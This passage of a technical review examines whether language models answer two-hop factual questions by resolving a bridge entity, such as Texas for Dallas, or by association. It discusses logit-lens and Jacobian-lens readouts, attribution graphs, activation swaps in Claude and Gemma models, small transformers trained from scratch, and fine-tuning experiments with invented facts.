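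Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of text changed different parts of the model. Resetting some layers to their values before fine-tuning showed that simple recall after narrative training depended mainly on the middle layers, while tasks that required reasoning depended on the lowest third. Resetting the upper two thirds and training again on the same narrative text raised two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2% in the 8B model. This may have helped because recalling a fact in lower layers leaves more layers for the second hop, although Balesni and colleagues saw no improvement from forcing the first fact into early layers.

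The 38.8% is hard to reconcile with their chance-level result, since random guessing among 20 animals gives only 5%. Zhang and colleagues used solved examples in the prompt, far fewer facts, and answers that the models already knew as ordinary words. Any of these could have made the task easier.

### Small models trained from scratch

Training a model from scratch allows even stricter control, because the model has no earlier associations. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) both use a design from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). The 2024 paper found that transformers learn to combine facts reliably only when training continues long after they have memorised the training data.

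The main model in each study has eight layers and the GPT-2 architecture. The data contain 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single meaningless token. Every entity has 20 facts, each linking it to a randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 facts. A two-hop question consists of a subject and two relations, and the model must supply the answer.

The model learns all 40,000 facts individually. Of these, 95% ("practised" facts) are also combined into 273,600 two-hop training questions, and the other 5% ("isolated" facts) appear only on their own. Each hop of a new question can use either type, which gives four kinds of question on which to test the model. The results below are from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

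| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80%, learned later |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost zero |

Ye and colleagues found the same pattern. They also showed that a model must practise a fact as a second hop to use it as one. When they used certain facts only as first hops in training, the model failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops.

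This may explain why Balesni and colleagues got such different results from similar questions. In their fully invented test triplets, both facts were isolated, as in the last row of the table. In the programming-language questions, the second fact came from pretraining, where the model may well have practised it as a second hop. If so, those questions belong in the second row. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* also fits this explanation, because it found that transformers seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions latently.

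*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces the failures to the upper layers. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up another fact. Blocking attention to the previous token in layers 6 to 8 had little effect on single-fact accuracy but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero.

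### When the bridge entity becomes readable

Both studies applied the logit lens at several stages of training. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, memorised answers were readable before any clear bridge entity was. The bridge entity emerged by layer 5 once the model could answer new questions. Here, a readable bridge entity seems to appear along with the ability to combine facts.

Ye and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same data. They measured how often they could decode the bridge entity from the layer-5 state at the first relation. For the figures marked "after further layers", they first inserted that state into another question and let the model process it, much as Patchscopes does.

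| Readout and type of first fact | Memorisation | Can answer new questions with practised facts | Can also use isolated first facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, practised | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Direct, isolated | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| After further layers, practised | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After further layers, isolated | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The bridge entity was readable in 92.1% of cases while the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that readability doesn't explain when reasoning emerges. They also report no significant gap between practised and isolated facts in the middle stage, when the model could use only the practised ones as first hops. That is true after further layers (99.9% and 98.6%), but the direct readout shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Readability therefore rises somewhat as the model improves, but it is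 already too high beforehand to serve as a sign of success.

The high starting point follows from the design. A single-fact prompt consists of a subject and a relation, and a two-hop question begins with the same two tokens. A token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at the first relation is identical in both. To answer the single-fact question, the model has to make the bridge entity readable there, whether or not it can use that entity for the second hop.

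Association with the subject can't explain the 92.1%, because the name alone would point to the right one of the subject's 20 facts only about 5% of the time. The readout would easily pass a relation-swap test. But at this stage the model could not use the result in a second hop on new questions, so even a perfect score on that test would show only that the model had recalled the first fact.

The two studies may have reached different results for the memorisation stage because they examined different moments and used different measures. A bridge entity can be the most likely word, and so count as decoded, while its probability is still fairly low. The model may also not have finished learning the single facts early in memorisation. In both accounts, the model answers the memorised questions without needing the bridge entity.

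### What tracked success instead

Moving hidden states between questions indicated success better than reading them out. Ye and colleagues took the state at the first relation of one two-hop question and inserted it at the same place in another. If the state represents a usable bridge entity, the model should apply the other question's second relation to the first question's bridge entity, answering r7(r1(e1)) instead of r7(r6(e5)). This almost never happened during memorisation. Once the model could answer new questions, it happened mainly with states from the middle layers at the first relation.

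*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used a gentler version of this test. It replaced the layer-5 state with one from a different single-fact prompt that leads to the same bridge entity, then checked whether the model still gave the original answer. To make sure the answer wasn't already stored further along, it also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer.

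Success was low early in training. It rose first for states from practised facts, as the model learned to answer new questions built from those facts, and later for states from isolated facts, as the model learned to use them as first hops. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, which shows that the model needed information from that state.

Both studies attribute the improvement to the model forming a common representation of each entity, whichever fact led to it. Ye and colleagues measured this with a cohesion score:

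cohesion = average of cos(hᵢ, c)

The vectors hᵢ are the states from different questions with the same bridge entity, c is their average, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A score near 1 means the states point in nearly the same direction. In the eight-layer model, cohesion rose together with accuracy. But when the researchers trained the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same data, cohesion settled early and accuracy rose only later. They therefore consider a common representation necessary but not sufficient, since the model also has to learn to use it.

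### Naming a bridge entity without being told the first fact

With invented facts, an experimenter can also remove the text that links a subject to its bridge entity. Doing this with natural facts would also remove the model's knowledge of the first fact. Ye and colleagues left some single facts out of training but kept two-hop questions that depend on them. For example, they didn't train the model on the fact that relation r1 leads from entity A to entity B, but they did train it on the answers to several questions that go from A through B to another entity. Those questions don't name B, so A and B could appear in the same training example only by accident, for instance if B was the answer to another question about A.

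After training, the model could nevertheless name B when given A and r1. It had apparently learned from the two-hop answers that "r1 of A" behaves like B, and it had learned to name B from other facts that lead to B. This shows that a bridge entity can become readable without regularly appearing alongside the subject.

The link still involves some co-occurrence, because the model can connect A and B only through the answers that both appear with in training. Ordinary text may occasionally work like this, if an article describes "the singer of 'Superstition'" at length without naming him. But most models will have processed plenty of text that contains both names, so we can't infer from this result where their readouts of Stevie Wonder come from.

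A more drastic version of the experiment had the opposite outcome. Ye and colleagues removed all the practised facts in their single form, keeping only the isolated facts and the two-hop questions built from the practised ones. At first, the model could name some of the missing bridge entities, but it soon lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. Apparently it was still using information about the bridge entity, but no longer in a form that led to the entity's name. Khandelwal and Pavlick may have seen a similar case in their film questions, where the director's name never appeared in the logit lens before a correct birth year.

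### How much invented facts reveal about ordinary pretraining

One objection to fine-tuning on invented facts is that a model may store them differently from facts it learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues reply that their models understood the new facts well enough to reason about them in a chain of thought. They also point to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". This failure affects both fine-tuned and pretrained models, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge have a similar form.

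This reply is only partly convincing, because Balesni and colleagues' own models could combine an invented fact with a natural one but not with another invented one. Something about the natural facts evidently made them easier to use, and Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a model learns to represent the bridge entity in a form suited to output, which may not work as the starting point for another lookup.

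Their bridge entities also appear in very few facts. Hay, for example, has only a spouse and a birthplace. A commenter in the discussion of *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* suggested that a model may need training on an entity in many settings to form a single representation of it, and an author found this plausible. The commenter later reported informally that Pythia 70M, a very small language model, could learn to match six linked items after training on 12 of the 30 possible directed links between them.

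The small models have a different problem, since their training data contain far more two-hop questions than ordinary text might, with 7.2 for every practised fact. Ye and colleagues defend this ratio by arguing that real text probably contains more chains of facts than isolated ones. But *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which models began to generalise only above a ratio of about 5.4, and reports a ratio of around 0.5 for the facts in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset based on Wikipedia. To test its looped model on real facts, the study had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people.

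Ye and colleagues found that their model could still learn to use isolated facts as first hops when their share was 20%, but not when it was 50% or 70%. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance about large language models, whose knowledge is much richer. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* also acknowledges that its setting differs from practice.

The failures also do not establish limits on current models, because Balesni and colleagues tested models from 2024. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 34% of three-hop questions about natural facts without writing out its reasoning, although no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

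The small models' greatest weakness as evidence in the co-occurrence dispute is that their associations are so even. The association account relies on uneven associations, such as "Superstition" appearing with Stevie Wonder far more often than with most other people. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to produce readouts that depend on the relation, but not how much it would rely on the relation if the subject's name alone were usually enough to identify the bridge entity.

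An experimenter could build that imbalance into the data, for example by mentioning an invented song with its producer ten times as often as with its singer, while stating both relations clearly in the training text. If the producer's name were still easier to read out than the singer's after "the singer of", the readout would reflect association more than the relation. None of these experiments varies the strength of association in this way.

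## Replacing Texas with California inside the model

In the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the bridge entity is Texas and the answer is Austin. Texas is also one of the names most closely associated with Dallas, so a readout of "Texas" fits both the resolution account and the association account.

Researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with one of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses the bridge entity to find the answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at Texas.

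### Finding Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons in such a model often perform many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features correspond to something a person can name. The researchers labeled them by examining the texts in which each feature was most active and the words it made the model more likely to produce.

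They then built an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influence one another and the answer. The graph keeps the original model's attention patterns and includes error terms for whatever the imitation misses. They removed the features that contributed little to the answer and grouped the important ones by hand.

Several of these features responded to different topics connected with Texas but were not specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers grouped them to represent the state. They put another feature, which responded to landmarks in central Texas, in a "say Austin" group because its most relevant effect in this sentence was to promote the word "Austin". These groupings involved judgement, but the researchers made them before measuring the effects of any intervention.

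In the graph, the features for "Dallas" activate the Texas group, with some contribution from those for "state". The word "capital" separately activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas group and these capital features raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut for this sentence.

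The graph retains only features that influence the answer, so finding Texas there is better evidence that the model uses it than finding it with the logit lens. But this example was selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes.

Questions about capitals seem to be among the easier cases. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automatic labelling method to 100 such questions, half with an American state as the bridge entity and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97, and human reviewers found relevant features in two of the other three. The bridge entity regularly contributes to the answer in these graphs, but we would expect the same if each city's name triggered its state or country by association.

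### Suppressing and replacing the Texas features

An attribution graph describes the imitation model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original. They set one group of features at a time to minus twice its normal value. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 98%, which fell to 6% when they suppressed the Texas features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became inactive, and the model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states.

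Suppressing the features for "state" had much less effect, and the probability of "Austin" was still 91%. This is some evidence against the idea that the model needs the relation to get from Dallas to Texas. But the word "containing" was still in the prompt, and the suppressed features may not include everything the model represents about "state".

The 6% after suppressing Texas doesn't measure how well the direct path from Dallas to Austin would work if the Texas feature were merely absent. Suppression gives the feature a negative value, which can push the model away from whatever the feature normally promotes, including "Austin".

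For the bridge swap, the researchers took a similar question about another city and recorded the activity of the features that represent its bridge entity. They then activated these features in the Dallas sentence while suppressing those for Texas. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with strength as a multiple of the recorded activity.

| City in the other question | Inserted bridge entity | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
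|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

It's hard to see how a memorised link could produce "Constantinople" in a sentence about Dallas, so the model must be taking the capital of whatever entity the researchers insert. The direct path from Dallas to Austin did not keep the model's answer as "Austin", at least under interventions this strong.

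Swapping in entities that are not American states required four times the strength needed for states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these entities fit less naturally into the computation the prompt triggers. Feature activity at eight times its usual level is also far outside the model's normal range, so the swaps to California and Georgia are better evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

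### The Jacobian lens

Finding features in this way requires a large second network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a simpler readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first translates a middle layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, with a matrix that the researchers estimate from the model's own behaviour:

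J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

Here h_l,t is the hidden state at token t after layer l, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at token t′, which is the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first state affects the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. If J_l were the identity matrix, the formula would give the logit lens.

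Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens picks up words that a hidden state tends to make the model output at some point, even if not next. It shows meaningful words in layers where the logit lens shows nothing interpretable, although the J-lens readouts from roughly the first third of the model are still noisy. It can only show single-token words. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate step and show the final answer.

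A readout of this kind isn't evidence that the model has worked out which state Dallas is in, rather than just associating Dallas with Texas. Articles that mention Dallas often mention Texas a few words later. A model that has learned to predict this would have "Texas" in its J-lens readout at "Dallas", whatever the sentence is about.

### Swaps with the J-lens

The J-lens also assigns each word a direction in the space of hidden states, which makes a more targeted swap possible. To exchange a source word s for a target word t, the method first measures how much of each the hidden state contains and then trades the two amounts:

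c = V† · h

h′ = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

V holds the directions for the two words, V† is its pseudo-inverse, c contains the amount of each direction in the hidden state, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" at every token changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues ran such swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, drawing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. A swap succeeded if the new entity's answer became the most likely output, which happened 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures could come from shortcuts or from directions that represent some entities badly. In a related test where the prompt named the entity, swaps failed mainly when the J-lens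 had barely detected that entity before the swap.

A swap could succeed trivially if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of that for "6", because swapping the animals would then also insert the answer. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers where each kind of swap worked. Swapping the bridge entity (the animal) took effect about 17 percent earlier (median), which would be hard to explain if it worked only by inserting the answer.

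In another control, they represented each bridge entity without using the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all entities. They divided the result into a part that a small set of J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, yet it had most of the effect:

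| What the researchers swapped (90 prompts) | Answer changed to fit the new entity |
|---|---|
| The word's J-lens direction | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Each average combines different clues and questions, so the later layers seem to use a representation of China, for example, that doesn't depend on how the prompt led to China. This is the common representation that Ye and colleagues considered necessary for two-hop answers in small models. It also means most of the information distinguishing one bridge entity from another may have little influence on the answer.

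### Texas at "Dallas" and Texas at the last word

Zahedi and colleagues tried versions of the Dallas question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it named the state or country, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich, or just repeated the city.

The J-lens typically finds the right state at the city's name from layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. The common phrase "Dallas, Texas" may simply explain the difference. Gemma predicts a comma after "Dallas", which would fit this phrase. The logit lens is best at finding the next token, while the J-lens can also detect the word after the comma.

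At "containing", the word just before the city, the J-lens's top words in various layers include Florida, Maryland and Arizona. The phrase "state containing" evidently brings up state names in general before the model reaches "Dallas". If "Dallas" then adds its own association with Texas, "Texas" could rank highest even if the model has not combined the relation with the city.

To test whether the model uses the state, Zahedi and colleagues removed the old state's direction from one hidden state and added the new one at four times the strength:

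h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + 4 |h · d_old| d_new

The unit vectors d_old and d_new are the directions for the two names. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin (92%) to Sacramento (89%). The table shows how often changes at the city's name produced the new capital.

| Change at the city's name | American cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
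| Swap the state or country, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city | 65% | 85% |
| Random change | 0% | 0% |

The state swap worked as often as copying the complete hidden state from a question about another city, and more often than swapping the city's own name. The second result is hard to explain if the model links the city directly to the capital, but it could also mean that the J-lens has better directions for states than for cities.

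From layer 23, the J-lens also shows "Texas" at the last word of the question, "is", and "Austin" appears there three layers later. This order is consistent with two-step reasoning, and the state appears before the capital at that position in 92% of the American questions. But swapping the state there produced the new capital in at most 8% of American pairs and 22% of the others. In the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

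For cities outside the United States, the readouts and the swaps support different explanations. At the last word, the capital became readable in the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of these questions. Zahedi and colleagues say a memorised link from city to capital would produce this pattern. Yet swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer 98% of the time. The model might retrieve the capital from the country at the city's name and pass both on together, or a memorised link might normally help but be overridden by a swap at four times the original strength. In either case, the order of the readouts alone would have been a poor guide to whether the model could use the country.

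### Why the same word can play different roles

A model can represent "Texas" as a word it is about to output or as an entity it is about to look up a fact about. Zahedi and colleagues compared the directions for these two uses. The logit-lens direction for a word makes the model output that word next, while the J-lens direction represents what later layers usually turn into that word. In Gemma, the two directions for the same word are almost perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06, but the cosine rises to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

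The two directions also have different effects. When Gemma was asked directly for the capital of a named country, swapping the country with J-lens directions at layer 20 produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, compared with 2% for logit-lens directions. Adding a capital's logit-lens direction to the last token could make the model say that capital from layer 7, but adding its J-lens direction worked reliably only from layer 28.

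The position of the changed hidden state also matters. A state at "Dallas" can pass information to every later token, including "is". Because "is" is the last token before the answer, changing its state can affect only the remaining layers at that position. To find out when the information moves, Zahedi and colleagues copied single hidden states from the Oakland question into the Dallas question. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24, and copying the state at the last word changed it from layer 25 onward.

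They conclude that the model uses the "Texas" at the city's name to find the capital, and that the "Texas" at the last word is readable but unused. The copies clearly support the claim that the city's name matters in the earlier layers. The failed swap at the last word is weaker evidence, because J-lens directions resemble output directions in the upper layers. Inserting "California" there may make the model output that word instead of changing which state it uses to find the capital. Information about Austin may also have already reached the last word, and swapping the state's name would not remove it.

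Whether a readable word affects the model's output can depend on the task, even at the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model eight short passages, each in a language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author in that language, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

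This is a problem for any study that treats a readable bridge entity as evidence of two-step reasoning. Biran and colleagues counted the bridge entity's presence at the final token as one sign that the first hop's result had moved there. In Gemma, the name appears at that position, but replacing it with another entity's name almost never makes the model give the corresponding answer.

### Restoring the bridge entity after an edit

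The experiments so far insert a wrong bridge entity and check whether the answer changes to match it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also does the reverse, inserting the right entity where a model fails. These failures come from fine-tuning a model on new facts. After learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the model can state this fact, but when asked who her country's head of state is, it often names the head of state of her old country.

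At one of the middle layers, the study replaced the hidden state at the end of the bridge description, such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. The replacement was the hidden state the original model forms at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". The test used the 213 questions described earlier.

Inserting the new entity raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Accuracy reached 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3 8B. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depends on which entity the researchers insert. The repairs from back-patching had no comparable control.

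The reverse swap also worked. In models trained so that the bridge description matched the new entity, putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. Inserting the new entity into unedited models in the same way produced the matching answer on 68% of questions in Qwen2.5, 57% in Llama 3 and 58% in Qwen3. Without the insertion, the same models answered 51%, 43% and 45% of questions about their original facts correctly. This difference suggests that some ordinary two-hop failures come from a poorly formed bridge entity, with the second fact intact, although the two conditions involve different bridge entities and so don't show a gain on the same facts.

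When the researchers inserted the entity into early to middle layers of unedited models (2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5), accuracy came close to the level they got by naming the entity in the question, but inserting it into late layers failed. This is consistent with the limited effect of a late swap in Gemma, and with what Biran and colleagues suspect, that some bridge entities emerge too late.

These results also help interpret the old answers that Ju and colleagues attributed to shortcuts. In Qwen2.5, the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model can therefore repeat an old answer because it still recalls the old bridge entity, without a direct link between subject and answer. Ju and colleagues used other models and editing methods, so this may explain only part of what they found.

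The logit lens would have been misleading here, because a bridge entity it can't find may still influence the answer. For 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5 could produce, the logit lens ranked the correct entity among the top ten words 78% of the time at the point where the model produced it. At the end of the corresponding bridge description, it did so at most 0.1% of the time in layers 8 to 26. Yet the model answered 54% of the 213 two-hop questions correctly before any edit.

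### What a bridge swap can and can't establish

A successful bridge swap shows that later parts of the model use the inserted representation to retrieve the matching second fact. For the questions where it works, this rules out the strict shortcut account, in which the bridge entity has no influence on the answer. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that contributes alongside the two-step path, as in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers amplify a representation in the strong swaps, it may also have more effect than it normally does.

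The origin of the bridge entity is a separate matter. If b is the model's representation of it, we can write the competing accounts of the first hop as

Resolution: b = f(subject, first relation)

Association: b = g(subject)

In both cases, the model then computes

answer = r2(b)

A swap sets b to a new value, b′, and checks whether the answer becomes r2(b′). Neither f nor g affects b′, because the researcher chooses it. The swap therefore can't distinguish a model that computes which state contains Dallas from one that represents Texas whenever "Dallas" appears, even in a question about the city's football team. Both would be equally likely to answer "Sacramento" after the swap. Yang and colleagues' method of nudging the hidden state towards the bridge entity has the same limitation.

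Some details of the Dallas experiments are more informative about the first hop, and they tend to support association. Suppressing "state" in Claude 3.5 Haiku barely affected the answer. In Gemma, the right state appears in the J-lens readout by layer 7, whereas Yu and colleagues found that the relation began to favour the requested name in LLaMA 2 7B only around layer 19 or 20. The comparison is loose, since the models and measures differ and Yu and colleagues placed the subject before the relation.

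Gurnee and colleagues also found that a question can control which concepts become readable. They gave a model identical passages after different questions. When the question asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" became readable at three places in one passage. When it asked only for the next word, "adjective" was never readable, although the model still supplied an adjective. The name of a passage's language, however, was readable at similar rates in every task. Bridge entities in factual recall could be readable only when the question calls for them, or they could be readable regardless of the question.

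Changing "state" to "country" in the Dallas prompt would test the co-occurrence explanation. "The capital of the country containing Dallas" keeps the same city and second relation, but the bridge entity becomes the United States and the answer becomes Washington. If Texas were just as active at "Dallas" in this version, association would explain most of its presence there. If the United States replaced Texas, the first relation would have to be affecting which entity is active, though a question about another city would still be needed to distinguish this from a general tendency to activate countries. The published Dallas experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma don't include this comparison.
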